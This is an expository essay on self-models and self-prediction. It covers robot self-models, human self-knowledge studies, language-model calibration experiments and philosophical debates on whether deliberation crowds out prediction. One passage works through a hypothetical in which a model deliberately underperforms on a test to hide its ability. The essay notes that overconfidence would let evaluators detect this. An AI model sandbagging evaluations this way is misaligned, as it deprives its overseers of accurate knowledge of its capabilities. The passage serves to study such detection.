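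Whether a robot should build a self-model or learn each task directly depends partly on how many tasks it has to do. Suppose building a self-model takes 1,000 movements, after which the robot can plan any new task without further trials, while learning a task directly takes 300. The self-model then takes fewer movements in total if the robot has at least four tasks to do. If the robot only ever does one task, or if its body changes so much after every two tasks that it has to rebuild the self-model, it would do better to learn each task directly.

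Kwiatkowski and colleagues similarly suggest that a simple organism with few tasks and a stable environment can manage with one fixed set of behaviours, while an animal with a complicated body and many tasks benefits from learning about its body separately. Their experiments show that this can make learning more efficient, but not that animals evolved self-models for this reason.

### Networks that predict their own activity

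Learning a self-model may also change the system that learns it. Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, trained neural networks to recognize handwritten digits, to identify objects in small photographs, or to judge whether film reviews were favourable. Some of the networks also had to predict the activity of their own internal units. Training minimized a combined error,

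*L* = *w*₁*L*₁ + *w*₂*L*₂

where *L*₁ is the error on the main task, *L*₂ is the error in predicting the network's own activity, and *w*₁ and *w*₂ set how much each counts.

A network that predicts its own activity can also change that activity, so training can reduce the prediction loss *L*₂ either by improving the predictions or by making the activity easier to predict. Premakumar and colleagues expected the second effect to make the networks simpler.

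They measured simplicity in two ways. The first was the spread of the weights in the network's final layer, since when many weights are close to zero, some of the inputs have little effect on the output. The second was the real log canonical threshold, which is roughly the number of parameters the network effectively uses. Before measuring either, they removed the outputs that predicted the network's own activity, so the networks they compared had the same structure.

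Both measures were generally lower in the networks that had learned to predict themselves, on all three tasks. The effective number of parameters usually fell further as training put more weight on self-prediction. Accuracy on the main task mostly stayed the same or dropped slightly, though it rose a little for the film reviews. When training put too much weight on self-prediction, the smallest networks failed to learn the digits properly.

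Graziano and his colleagues propose that when an agent becomes easier for itself to predict, it should also become easier for others to predict. This could help animals that cooperate, such as lions hunting together. They didn't test this idea, and a network with simpler weights doesn't necessarily behave in ways that others can predict more easily.

The experiments also don't show how much of the effect is due to self-modelling in particular. The comparison networks had no extra task, so a different extra task might have simplified the networks too. And the self-modelling networks reported their units' current activity but didn't use those reports to predict what they would do in another situation, so they resemble a robot that reads its battery level more than one that works out whether the charge will get it across the building.

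### Is the arm self-aware?

Lipson told Columbia Engineering that self-modelling is "a primitive form of self-awareness", though he called the arm's version trivial compared with a human's. An academic disagreed, telling *New Scientist* that the method might lead to useful applications "but not self-awareness" (repeated in Baum, 2022, *MIRROR, MIRROR Scientists built a ‘self-aware’ robot that can PERCEIVE itself*).

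They may partly be using the word differently. In *Sensorimotor representation learning for an "active self" in robots*, Nguyen, Georgie and colleagues (2020) distinguish the body schema from the sense of being the one who causes an action and the sense of being the one who undergoes an experience. The body schema represents the body's structure and position and guides its movements. The arm has something like a body schema, but its success at touching balls and avoiding blocks doesn't show that it has either of the two senses.

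The arm also had an easier task than Ismael and Pollock's imagined robot, which had to discover which of the hands it saw were its own. Chen and colleagues pointed their cameras at the arm and trained the network on the arm's shape, so the robot never had to work out which object in the room it was.

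## Does an agent know its own abilities better than an observer does?

An agent often knows little more about its own abilities than a well-informed observer does, and sometimes it knows less. People judge their own anxiety better than their friends do, but their friends judge their intelligence better. A language model seems to be no better than other models at predicting whether its answers will be right.

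The ice argument raises this question because the agent treats itself as one more animal of a certain weight. A second animal on the bank could watch the same crossings, see the agent's size, and predict just as well whether the ice would hold it. The agent could do better only if it had privileged access, meaning information about itself that the observer lacked. In *Bright Spots and Blind Spots in Self-Knowledge* (2010), an essay for the National Humanities Center, the psychologist Simine Vazire pointed out that it is hard to say how much people know about themselves without a comparison, so she compares their beliefs about themselves with what their friends and families believe about them.

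### Good intentions

Epley and Dunning (2000), in *Feeling "holier than thou"*, asked people to predict how generously they and others would act in various situations, then compared the predictions with what people did. Dunning (2013), in *The paradox of knowing*, gives the figures for a charity's flower sale. Of the students asked, 83% said they would buy a daffodil, and on average they expected 56% of their peers to buy one. Only 43% bought one. The students overestimated themselves by 40 percentage points and their peers by 13.

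The same thing happened in a laboratory game in which players could cooperate with a partner or betray him. Among the players, 84% said they would cooperate and they expected 64% of the others to, while 61% actually did. In another experiment, which Cornell University News Service's *Americans aren't as nice as they think they are* (2001) describes, students said they would give about half of a $5 fee to charity and that others would give about $1.80. The average gift was $1.53. (The gifts came to $19.89 in total, so this average comes from only 13 students.)

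Epley and Dunning traced part of the difference to how people use base rates, meaning how often people in general do something. People used base rates to predict what others would do, but were reluctant to use them to predict their own behaviour. In terms of the ice argument, the students had learned the pattern from other people's behaviour but didn't apply it to themselves.

A person can be too optimistic about herself and still know herself better than others do. If everyone overstates their chance of voting by 30 points, the people who give the highest numbers may still be the most likely to vote. Dunning tested for this using the correlation between predictions and behaviour, which is 1 if the predictions track behaviour perfectly and 0 if they don't track it at all. In one study of voting, the correlation was 0.51 for people's predictions about themselves and 0.48 for predictions by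 fellow students who had only five pieces of information about the person.

The fellow student may partly have been using the voter's own self-knowledge, but without her optimism, so this result is weaker evidence against self-knowledge than it seems. In a similar voting study, the information included how pleased the voter would be if her candidate won, which only she could have supplied.

Observers can also be wrong about how people in general behave. In an experiment on helping, a research assistant spilled a box of jigsaw pieces in front of students who were either alone or in a group of three. Other students put their own chance of helping at about 90% in both situations, and expected 72% of other people to help when alone and 50% in a group. In fact, 50% helped when alone and 23% in a group. The students predicted fairly accurately how much less other people would help in a group, but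 they expected far too much help from everyone.

Buying a daffodil also depends more on willingness than on ability, since any of the students could presumably have bought one. But observers can also be better at predicting ability. Dunning cites a study in which supervisors and peers predicted surgical trainees' final exam results better than the trainees did. *Others’ predictions of your performance are usually more accurate*, a forum post, describes a study in which Cornell students predicted their next exam grade, as did an anonymous peer who knew only a score. According to Dunning, people give too much weight to the grade they are aiming for when they predict their own results, and more weight to past grades when they predict someone else's.

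### What friends can see

Vazire (2010), in *Who Knows What About a Person?*, predicted that the answer would depend on the trait. People would judge themselves more accurately than others do on traits that are hard to observe, such as anxiety. Others would be more accurate about traits that people badly want to have, such as intelligence, because it is hard for people to be objective about themselves on those traits.

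Vazire had 165 people rate themselves, and collected ratings of each from four friends and up to four strangers. According to Washington University in St. Louis' *Others may know us better than we know ourselves, study finds* (2010), she checked the ratings by giving the 165 people an intelligence test and putting them in a group discussion with no appointed leader to see who took charge. They also had to talk for two minutes about what they liked and disliked about their bodies while stern experimenters filmed them in a cramped room.

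People's own ratings were the most accurate for anxiety, and friends' ratings were the most accurate for intelligence and creativity. Everyone, including strangers, was about equally accurate in judging how outgoing a person was. Averaged over all the traits, people who knew someone well were as accurate as the person herself.

Vazire wrote in an article for the Association for Psychological Science that friends often rate people's intelligence even higher than people rate their own. Friends still tended to rate the cleverest people highest, whereas people's ratings of themselves were almost unrelated to their actual intelligence, with some far too high and others far too low. These errors are harder to correct than the daffodil buyers' optimism. An observer who knows that people overstate their generosity by 40 points can subtract 40, but no single correction will fix ratings that are too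 high for some people and too low for others.

In *The self–other knowledge asymmetry in cognitive intelligence, emotional intelligence, and creativity*, Neubauer, Pribil and colleagues (2018) tested more specific abilities in 448 Austrian pupils aged about 14 or 18. They also asked each pupil and two randomly chosen classmates to estimate the pupil's abilities. Pupils and classmates both had some insight into the pupil's numerical ability and creativity. Among the 14-year-olds, only classmates could judge verbal ability, and nobody could judge spatial ability. The 18-year-olds had some insight into their own verbal and spatial abilities. Only the pupils themselves could judge how well they managed their own emotions.

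These results conflict with Vazire's finding that her participants judged their own creativity poorly. The comparison also favoured the pupils, because they estimated each ability immediately after taking the test for it, when they could still remember how hard they had found it. Their classmates hadn't watched them take it. Neubauer and colleagues also set a low standard for insight. They counted any correlation of at least 0.2 with the test scores, so the estimates could account for as little as 4% of the differences in pupils' scores.

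### Finding someone who has already tried

If people aren't especially good judges of themselves, they may do better by looking for someone similar. The psychologists Ladd Wheeler, René Martin and Jerry Suls developed the proxy model to explain how people answer the question "Can I do X?" when they have never tried X. According to a grant summary on Grantome, earlier theories hadn't systematically explained how people answer it by comparing themselves with others. Studies at the time mostly looked at comparisons people make to feel better or protect their self-image, rather than to find out what they can do.

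In the proxy model, a person predicts whether she can do a task by finding a proxy, someone who has already attempted it and who did about as well as she did on a related task. Suppose Mia wants to know whether she can carry a 25 kg pack over a mountain pass. Jo has done it, and on an earlier hike they each carried 15 kg up the same hill in two hours. If both were going as fast as they could, Mia has good reason to think she can manage the pass.

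She has much less reason to think so if Jo was strolling. Jo would then be stronger than her time on the hill suggested, and Jo's success on the pass would be weak evidence of Mia's chances. This is why the model requires the proxy to have made a maximum effort on the related task. If Mia doesn't know how hard Jo was trying, she can instead use Jo's standing on what *Social Comparison*, a review by Suls, Martin and Wheeler, calls related attributes, such as age, height or training.

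Four experiments tested whether people reason this way. When participants knew that a proxy had tried as hard as possible, the proxy's earlier performance affected how well they expected to do on a new task. They considered whether the proxy resembled them in other relevant ways when the proxy's effort was unclear, but not when they knew the proxy had made a full effort. Participants therefore used the evidence as they should under the model, but this doesn't show that their predictions were accurate.

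An agent with a proxy may not need to know which of its own properties matters. At the lake, an animal might notice that it and a companion sink equally deep in the same mud. If the companion then crosses the ice safely, the animal can expect to get across too, without estimating its own weight or even knowing that weight matters. How deep they sink also depends partly on the shape of their feet, which a comparison of weights would miss.

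But an observer who had watched both animals in the mud could make the same prediction. Anyone who saw Mia and Jo on the hill could also work out Mia's chances on the pass, unless Mia had been hiding how tired she was. Mia has privileged access to her own effort, so if she knows that she was strolling while Jo was struggling, she can be more confident than the observer.

### Judging someone else's reach

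People can also judge what another person's body can do just by looking. In *Relating spatial perspective taking to the perception of other's affordances*, observers estimated how high they could reach and how high someone of a different size could reach. The observers sometimes stood on a step, which raised their eyes, while the other person stayed on the floor. The ratio of estimated to actual reach was close to 1 for both people.

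*Can I Choose a Throwable Object for You?* reports that observers accurately judged how high others could reach with a jump, even if they had never seen them jump. Jumping should be harder to judge because it depends on strength as well as height. Observers could also see the difference when experimenters attached weights to the jumpers. So when a load changes how someone moves, an observer can get some information about it without being told.

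In *Perceiving the affordance of interceptability for another*, Damle, Bootsma and Zaal (2025) tested judgements that people have to make within about a second. A woman used a slider to move a paddle along the bottom of a screen and intercept falling balls, calling "no" whenever she thought she couldn't reach one. The researchers then replayed 150 of her attempts to 36 observers, who had to call "no" when they thought she would miss. The observers made about as many calls as she had, at similar times, whether or not they had practised the task themselves, and whether or not they could see the last quarter of the ball's fall.

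The recording may have helped the observers. Once the woman had called "no", she was free to stop trying, and the observers could see her paddle, so its slowing down might have revealed her decision. They also judged only one person, whose limits may have been typical. Still, she had no obvious advantage over strangers who saw only a moving white rectangle.

### Asking a language model whether it will succeed

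Researchers can get the same kind of prediction from a language model by asking it, before it attempts a question or task, for the probability that it will succeed. They then have it make the attempt and compare the probabilities with the results.

A set of predictions can be good in two ways. They are well calibrated if the model succeeds on about 70% of the tasks it gives a 70% chance, and similarly for other numbers. They discriminate well if the tasks it can do get higher numbers than the tasks it can't. Researchers often measure discrimination with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher prediction than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1.

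In an influential early paper, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that large models could estimate fairly well whether their own proposed answers were true. They also trained models to estimate, before proposing an answer, the probability that they knew it. These estimates were good on familiar kinds of question but less well calibrated on new kinds.

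In *Looking Inward* (2024), Felix Binder and colleagues also compared a model's predictions about itself with other models' predictions about it. They found that a model could predict simple properties of its own short replies better than other models could. It had no advantage in predicting whether a user's hints would sway its answers, and for some properties of longer replies it did no better than guessing the most common behaviour. They suggested that a model might predict its reply by simulating it internally, which would work only if the reply was short enough to simulate before producing the first word.

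The chess program discussed earlier can predict its own move in a new position by running its search there. A language model can't run itself on a question this way before it answers. In *The Self-Execution Benchmark*, Ezra, Weizman and Azaria (2025) asked models to predict whether they would find a question difficult, whether they would refuse to answer it, and what associations they would produce. The models generally did poorly, and larger or more capable ones weren't consistently better.

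In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) first asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to estimate their chance of success on each of 1,140 short programming tasks. They turned off the models' hidden reasoning, because a model that could reason at length might solve the task before giving its estimate, which would then no longer be a prediction.

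All the models were overconfident, but most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they wouldn't. More capable Claude models tended to be less overconfident and to make this distinction better. The GPT and Llama models showed no such trend.

Barkan and colleagues then made failure cost money. They offered each model nine programming contracts in a row. Each contract paid $1 for success, cost $1 for failure, and cost nothing to decline. The model could see how its earlier contracts had turned out. They chose tasks so that the model could do half of them, so a model that accepted every contract would make nothing on average, and one with perfect foresight would make 50 cents per contract offered. They repeated this with 512 sequences.

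Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half of the contracts, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and roughly broke even. Sonnet improved by being choosier, not by getting better at telling which contracts it could complete. For example, suppose a model earns $1 for each job it completes and loses $1 for each one it fails. It can do five of ten jobs, and three of those are among the five it thinks it is most likely to complete. It makes nothing if it accepts all ten, but $1 if it accepts only its top five.

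Every model's average prediction stayed above 50%, even after repeated failures. An observer who counted the results and predicted 50% every time would have been better calibrated, but unable to tell easy jobs from hard ones. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their estimates, so the estimates were the main problem. Like the students in Epley and Dunning's experiments, the models had a useful base rate available but didn't fully use it when predicting their own results.

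Working through a long task does not always make a model less overconfident. Barkan and colleagues gave ten models 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, and allowed up to 70 actions on each, such as reading a file or running a program. After every action, the model estimated its chance of eventual success. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, but it also rose slowly on tasks they went on to fail. Only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. Models that reasoned at length before acting did no better than the others.

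Some tests in SWE-bench Verified reject correct solutions, which may explain part of the apparent overconfidence. The newest models in the experiment, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025, and later models may predict their own performance better.

Overconfidence can make some kinds of deception easier to detect. Suppose a model can answer 60 of 100 test questions but believes it can answer 80, including those 60. It wants to hide its ability by scoring 50, so it deliberately gets 30 of the 80 wrong. It tries to answer the other 50 correctly but can answer only about three quarters of them, so it scores about 38. Barkan and colleagues think that current models would undershoot their target by enough for evaluators to notice.

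They didn't test whether an outside observer could have predicted the same successes and failures. Their results therefore show how much models can predict about themselves, but not whether any of that knowledge is unavailable to an observer.

### Good calibration without privileged access

To show that it has privileged access to its own abilities, an agent has to predict them better than an observer who has the same record of its behaviour. Otherwise, the agent might just be using that record, as anyone could.

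Suppose a model answers 100 geography questions and gets 90 right, then answers 100 arithmetic questions and gets 40 right. From then on, it gives itself a 90% chance on every geography question and a 40% chance on every arithmetic question. If its performance stays the same, its predictions will be perfectly calibrated. They will also discriminate quite well. Among 200 new questions of the same kinds, it will get 130 right and 70 wrong, which makes 9,100 ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one:

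- In 90 × 60 = 5,400 pairs, the right answer is in geography and the wrong one in arithmetic, so the right answer had the higher prediction.
- In 90 × 10 + 40 × 60 = 3,300 pairs, both answers are in the same subject, so the predictions tie.
- In the other 400 pairs, the wrong answer had the higher prediction.

Counting ties as half, the AUROC is (5,400 + 1,650)/9,100, or about 0.77. But the model used only its scores in two subjects, so an observer who knew those scores could make the same predictions.

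A fair test of whether a model knows its own abilities better than an observer does needs an observer that sees the same questions and knows about as much geography as the model. For example, a model might give itself a 97.5% chance on each of 80 geography questions and get 78 right, and a 60% chance on each of another 20 and get 12 right. It would seem to know which questions it was likely to get wrong, but an observer who read them might notice that the 20 were about tiny islands, which most people find hard.

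### Can another model predict just as well?

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Generalized Correctness Models*. They recorded which questions two large models, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B, each got right in MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions on many subjects. They then trained each model to predict its own results and the other's.

When the predictor could see both the question and the answer, Qwen was better than Llama at judging both models' answers. This was probably because Qwen knew more of the correct answers, rather than because of self-knowledge. It got 83.5% of the questions right, compared with Llama's 78.3%.

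Xiao and colleagues then hid the answers, so both models had to predict success from the question alone. The two models predicted either model's results about equally well. In their main example, accuracy was 77.6% when Llama was trained and 78.2% when Qwen was trained.

Those two figures are less informative than they look. If Llama gets 78.3% of the questions right, a predictor that always expected it to succeed would score about 78%. That leaves little room for improvement, so a small amount of private knowledge might not show up in the accuracy. But Xiao and colleagues report similar results for other models and for models without special training, and nothing suggests a large advantage.

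They next trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on the records of eight models. This general predictor received the question, the answer and the name of the model that wrote the answer. The table compares the AUROC of its judgments of three other models' answers with the AUROC of those models' own confidence in them.

| Model that gave the answers | Its own confidence | General predictor | Records used in training |
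|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | 0.584 | 0.849 | Yes |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.643 | 0.876 | No |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.861 | 0.877 | No |

The predictor's lead was largest over Llama and Phi, whose own confidence was only a little better than guessing. It also slightly outdid Qwen3-32B, a stronger model whose results it had never seen. However, the predictor had trained on thousands of graded answers, while the models' own confidence came without such training. The table shows that an outsider can learn to judge a model's answers well, but it doesn't rule out that the model could learn to do the same.

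When Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B only on its own record, it predicted its own correctness with an AUROC of 0.835. The general predictor, which is the same model trained on eight models' records, reached 0.867. It had about eight times as many training examples, which may explain much of the difference. Even so, other models' successes and failures were useful evidence about Qwen3-8B, just as other animals' crossings are useful evidence about the agent at the lake.

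Other models' records help because models tend to get the same questions wrong. The predictor also used its own knowledge of the subject and the phrasing of an answer, which can sound more or less confident. An outsider has access to all of this. When Xiao and colleagues removed the models' names from a version of the predictor that saw only the chosen answer, its accuracy fell from 78.9% to 76.3%. So it had learned something about individual models, but most of its skill didn't depend on knowing which model it was judging.

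The general predictor had more trouble with a new kind of question than with a new model. After training on MMLU, it could still distinguish right answers from wrong ones on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. But its probabilities differed from the actual success rates by about 10 percentage points on average, compared with about 2 points for a predictor trained on TriviaQA. Adjusting its probabilities with 5% of the TriviaQA data reduced the error to about 3 points. An outside observer therefore needs some record of how models do on the same kind of task.

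These experiments concern whether answers are correct, which depends on the world as well as on the model. A model might have perfect access to how strongly it favours "Sydney" as the capital of Australia, but that wouldn't reveal that the answer is wrong. Similarly, an animal can't judge how thick the ice is by sensing its own weight. Xiao and colleagues note that researchers still disagree about whether models have privileged access to other things, such as their own preferences.

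### What an observer can't see

An agent has an advantage when something the observer can't see affects the result. This is why Vazire's participants judged their own anxiety well, and why Mia may know more about her chances than someone who saw her finish the hill. Suppose an 80 kg man has just crossed ice that can hold 90 kg, and a 75 kg woman is about to follow him with 20 kg of camera equipment hidden under her coat. Her friend doesn't know about the equipment and reasonably expects the ice to hold. Only the woman knows that she weighs 95 kg in all and should stay off.

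A language model has fewer advantages of this kind over its developers. They can run copies of it on the same task a hundred times and count the successes, while the model ordinarily has no record of its earlier attempts. A copy that fails doesn't harm the others, so the developers can learn even from the kind of failure that would kill an animal on the ice. They can also try to read the model's confidence from its internal activity, which the model may not be able to report. A model could still have an advantage partway through a long job if it had found something in the files that its developers hadn't seen.

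People can make better use of what they know about themselves by starting with what happened to others. Dunning recommends asking what other people would do in the same situation, or leaving the prediction to someone who knows you a little. The woman at the lake can also start with how people of her size have fared on the ice, as her friend does, and then take the camera into account.

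## Where does self-prediction fail in principle?

Self-prediction fails in principle when any prediction the agent could make would change what it does and so turn out wrong. It also fails when an agent tries to track every detail of its own workings as they happen. Neither problem stops an animal from judging whether ice will hold it, because the animal's expectation doesn't affect whether the ice breaks.

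### What an agent could do and what it will do

An agent can predict whether it could do something without being able to predict whether it will choose to. A 70 kg animal that has seen a 90 kg animal cross the ice can be fairly sure the ice would hold it too, and still not know whether it will step on it, perhaps because it hasn't decided whether it's hungry enough.

The two questions also differ in how the answer depends on the prediction. Suppose an agent gives an outcome probability *p*, and let *f*(*p*) be the outcome's actual probability once the agent has made that prediction. The prediction is accurate if *f*(*p*) = *p*.

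When an animal predicts whether ice will hold it, the actual chance *f* doesn't depend on the prediction *p*. If the ice has a 99% chance of holding a 70 kg animal, it has that chance whether the animal expects 10% or 100%. Only one prediction is accurate, and the animal can look for it as it would for any other fact. (A frightened animal may tread more heavily, so *f* may vary slightly even here.) When the outcome depends on the agent's nerve or decision, *f* can vary with *p*, so there may be several accurate predictions or none.

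### The climber's leap

*Self-Verifying Beliefs* (Lee, 1999) quotes a passage by the philosopher William James about a climber in the Alps whose only escape is a terrible leap. The climber has never made such a leap, so he has no evidence that he can. If he feels sure of himself, his confidence steadies his feet and he may manage what would otherwise have been impossible. If he is afraid, or thinks it wrong to rely on an untested assumption, he hesitates until he is exhausted, jumps in despair and falls.

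Suppose climbers who believe "I can" make the leap 80% of the time, and those who believe "I can't" make it 30% of the time. Either belief then tends to come true. An observer who knows which belief a climber holds should predict 80% or 30% accordingly. An observer who knows only that half of all climbers are confident should predict 55%. The climber can't check his confidence first and then predict, because his prediction is part of his confidence.

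He can therefore use the evidence to predict what would happen under each belief, but not to choose between them. The evidence doesn't support certainty in either case. James's climber is sure he won't miss, though on these figures he would miss one leap in five.

The same figures could arise even if confidence made no difference. Strong climbers might be both more confident and better at leaping, in which case a weak climber who talked himself into confidence would still have only a 30% chance. James's argument requires that confidence itself improve the leap.

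Some evidence suggests that confidence can improve performance. In a 1979 experiment, Weinberg, Gould and Jackson had people compete at holding a leg outstretched. They told some that their opponent was a university athlete and others that the opponent had a knee injury. People who thought they faced the injured opponent held out longer, although the researchers had arranged for everyone to lose. Moritz, Feltz and colleagues (2000) reviewed 45 studies and found an average correlation of 0.38 between people's confidence in a sporting task and their performance, but much of that may be because good athletes know they are good. Vancouver and colleagues (2002) found that players of a code-breaking game tended to do worse after becoming more confident, apparently because they took less care. These results make James's story plausible for tasks that depend on effort, though a leap also depends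 on judging the distance.

Confidence comes in degrees, and this changes the problem. Let *c* be the chance of success that the climber gives himself, and suppose that his actual chance rises steadily with it:

*f*(*c*) = 0.3 + 0.5*c*

If a climber's chance of success rises linearly with his confidence, from 30% when he gives himself no chance to 80% when he is certain, then his only accurate prediction is 60%, since 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6. If he starts at 90% and works out that his real chance is 75%, his confidence drops to 75%, which lowers his real chance to 67.5%. Each further correction brings his prediction closer to 60%. If his chance were instead 30% whenever his confidence was below 50%, and 80% otherwise, predictions of 30% and 80% would both be accurate.

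Suppose he could also wait for rescue, with a 70% chance of surviving. In the steady case, a climber with an accurate view of himself would wait, because leaping would give him only a 60% chance. A climber who was wrongly certain of success would leap and survive 80% of the time. The first climber's accurate self-knowledge therefore lowers his chance of survival by 10 percentage points. But a habit of certainty would be dangerous at a wider gap, where even a confident climber would have only a 20% chance of surviving the leap.

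### Is he entitled to believe it?

James was arguing against W. K. Clifford, who held in *The Ethics of Belief* that it is always wrong to believe something on insufficient evidence. By Clifford's rule, the climber should suspend judgement. James replied that suspending judgement isn't neutral, because a climber who does so will hesitate and probably fall. He claimed more generally that "faith in a fact can help create the fact" (quoted in Epoché Magazine, 2026).

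A follower of Clifford could concede part of this. If the climber has good evidence that confident climbers succeed 80% of the time, and he notices that he is confident, then the evidence supports believing he has an 80% chance of success. He hasn't believed anything in advance of the evidence, because his confidence is part of it. The philosopher David Velleman goes further and argues that agents have "epistemic freedom" about their own actions, meaning that they may believe any of several things about what they will do, because whichever they believe will come true. Neither position quite covers James's climber, who has never made such a leap or, as far as James tells us, seen anyone else make one, and so doesn't know that his confidence would be enough.

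The climber may also be unable to believe he will make the leap just because believing it would help. Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, argues that nobody can believe something at will, because reasons that bear on whether something is true are different from reasons for doing something. The fact that confidence would save the climber's life is an excellent reason to want it, but it is evidence that he will make the leap only if he also thinks he can become confident. He might do better to picture the landing or remember a shorter leap that went well.

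### Predicting a choice while making it

Choices raise a different problem, because evidence that an agent will do something, however strong, is not a decision to do it. Hieronymi gives the example of someone who expects to lose a match. She might expect this because of evidence, such as her opponent's record, or because she has decided to lose on purpose, perhaps to save her strength. Evidence bears on whether she will lose, which is a different question from whether to lose. Her reasons for saving her strength bear on the second question.

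Some philosophers hold that deliberating about a choice and predicting it can't go together, or, in Isaac Levi's slogan, that deliberation crowds out prediction. Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, distinguishes two versions. The weak thesis is that someone who is choosing can't give any of her options a probability of zero or one. The strong thesis, which Wolfgang Spohn and Levi defend, is that she can't give them any probabilities.

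Spohn's argument is about bets, because decision theorists often measure how strongly someone believes something by the odds at which she would bet on it. If a woman thinks rain is 70% likely, a bet that pays $10 if it rains is worth $7 to her. Now suppose she is deciding whether to cross a frozen lake. She would rather walk round, but would cross for anything more than $4. Someone offers her a bet that costs $10 and pays $15 if she crosses. She would gain $5 by buying it and crossing, so she should accept. If the bet costs $4 and pays $6, she would gain only $2, so she should decline. The odds are the same in both cases, so her willingness to bet depends on whether the gain is enough to make her cross, and doesn't measure how likely she thought she was to cross.

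Levi's argument starts from her original preference for walking round. Suppose a bet pays $10 if she walks round. She can make sure of winning, so she should be willing to pay up to $10 for it. If the price she would pay measures her belief, she must be certain that she will walk round. But Levi holds that an action isn't an option for someone who is certain she won't do it, so crossing would not be an option and she would have nothing to decide. The same would happen in every choice, so the principles of rational choice would never rule out any option. To avoid this, Levi concludes that, while she deliberates, she shouldn't assign probabilities to what she will do. In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007), he clarifies that she could have such probabilities without contradiction, but that they would be useless for working out what to do.

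Rabinowicz replies that Levi has shown only that she would accept the package of taking the bet and walking round. He compares her to a motorist stuck behind a slow vehicle, who is willing to swerve and accelerate but wouldn't accelerate if he doubted that he would swerve. Levi answers that if the package is an option, choosing it leaves no doubt that she will do both parts. Levi seems right, but this makes the bet part of her decision, which is a reason to stop using its price to measure her belief. As Rabinowicz says of bets that change the probabilities they are supposed to measure, this shows that an agent's bets can fail to match her beliefs, not that the beliefs don't exist.

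He also describes an arrangement that could in theory measure them. The woman agrees to trade a bet on her crossing at a fixed price, with no idea whether she will have to buy it or sell it, so the agreement gives her no new reason to cross or to stay off the ice. Suppose the bet pays $20 and she thinks she is 25% likely to cross, which makes it worth $5. At a price of $6 she might have to buy it for more than it's worth, and at $4 she might have to sell it for less. If she judges the agreement by its worst case, she will accept only a price of $5, which reveals the 25%. Rabinowicz admits this would hardly work in practice, because people usually have some idea what the other side wants.

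### What would be lost without such predictions

The strong thesis has a consequence that is hard to accept. Suppose the woman thinks her chance of getting wet today is 20% if she crosses, zero if she walks round, and 5% overall. Then she must think she is 25% likely to cross, because 25% of 20% is 5%. So if deliberation prevents her from having a probability for crossing, it must also prevent her from having one for getting wet. Defenders of the thesis accept this.

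Hájek's *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* gives several more objections. A man choosing between red and white wine for dinner might reasonably think in the afternoon that he is 50% likely to choose red. According to the thesis, he must stop having any such estimate when he starts to deliberate and have one again once he has decided, though he hasn't learned anything that would justify dropping it. People also seem to make such estimates while they deliberate. If a university raises its job offer by $10,000, a candidate who is still undecided can sensibly think herself more likely to accept.

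Hájek also disputes Levi's claim that a deliberating agent must be certain of choosing rationally. Most people have evidence that they sometimes don't. Even someone who was certain of it might need time to work out which choice was rational, and could assign probabilities to her choices in the meantime. An agent can also be certain that she won't do something and still be able to do it. For example, diners can be sure they won't order a glass of petrol even if the restaurant sells it.

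Spohn argues more simply that people choose the option they like best, however probable they think that choice is, so these probabilities have no use. Rabinowicz suggests a few uses. Someone might spend less time considering options she is unlikely to take, and in some cases her leanings are evidence about the world. In a well-known puzzle, a man tries to escape Death by going to Aleppo or staying in Damascus, knowing that Death has predicted which city he will choose and will be waiting there. As he leans towards Aleppo, he becomes more confident that Death is in Aleppo, which makes Damascus look better, and so on. His trouble is hard to describe without giving him probabilities for his own choice.

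Joyce (2007), in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, argues that a deliberating agent's beliefs about her immediate actions are closely tied to the causes of those actions. By making up her mind, she can create evidence that outweighs everything she knew about her habits. Joyce also says she may ignore evidence about what she is likely to do. A smoker may know that he has lit a cigarette every previous evening, but if he firmly decides not to tonight, his decision gives him new evidence that an observer who knows only his record lacks.

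Liu and Price (2019) argue in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* that Joyce and Levi disagree mostly about words when they dispute whether people can have probabilities for their own present choices. The mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey measured belief by bets, a method that leaves no place for such probabilities. He counted a leaning towards an option as part of an intention, while Joyce counts it as a kind of belief. Liu and Price imagine a man whose digital assistant tracks how likely he is to do various things. Whether he has probabilities for his own choices depends on whether the assistant counts as part of him.

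Changing the words doesn't settle everything. *Deliberation and Prediction* (2016) argues that Hájek overlooks the most plausible form of the thesis and the puzzle that leads people to believe it. The puzzle is how someone who is deciding should treat evidence about what she is likely to decide.

Hieronymi answers that a person can accept a prediction about her own decision and still make that decision. Suppose a woman is considering whether to adopt a child, and a close friend is sure that she will. She trusts the friend and comes to believe it too, but she hasn't yet seen for herself why she should adopt. She doesn't have to forget the prediction while she works through her reasons, and as they persuade her, it looks more and more likely to be right. Hieronymi distinguishes this from predicting that she will die someday, which she can only plan around because no decision of hers would change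 it. Whether she adopts does depend on her decision, even if she is certain what she will decide.

The replies seem good enough to defeat the strong thesis, at least if holding a belief doesn't require being willing to bet on it. But predicting what you will do still doesn't replace deciding what to do. If a woman has crossed the lake on nine of the last ten mornings, she can reasonably think she is 90% likely to cross today, but that figure gives her no further reason to think the ice will hold.

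For the ice argument, she needs to know only how likely the ice is to break if she crosses. She can estimate this before she has any view about whether she will cross. As Ramsey pointed out, someone can have a degree of belief in a result given an action without any definite belief about whether she will act.

She can still predict her later choices. If she tends to panic and stop halfway across, she should take that into account while she is still on the bank. Ramsey allowed this kind of self-prediction and gave the example "Shall I be able to keep it up?"

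### A program that contains its own text

Minsky pointed out that a machine can print out its entire description and still have room to carry out any other computation. He denied that there was any paradox in a machine containing a complete description of itself, even though that description would seem to need to include a description of itself, and so on forever.

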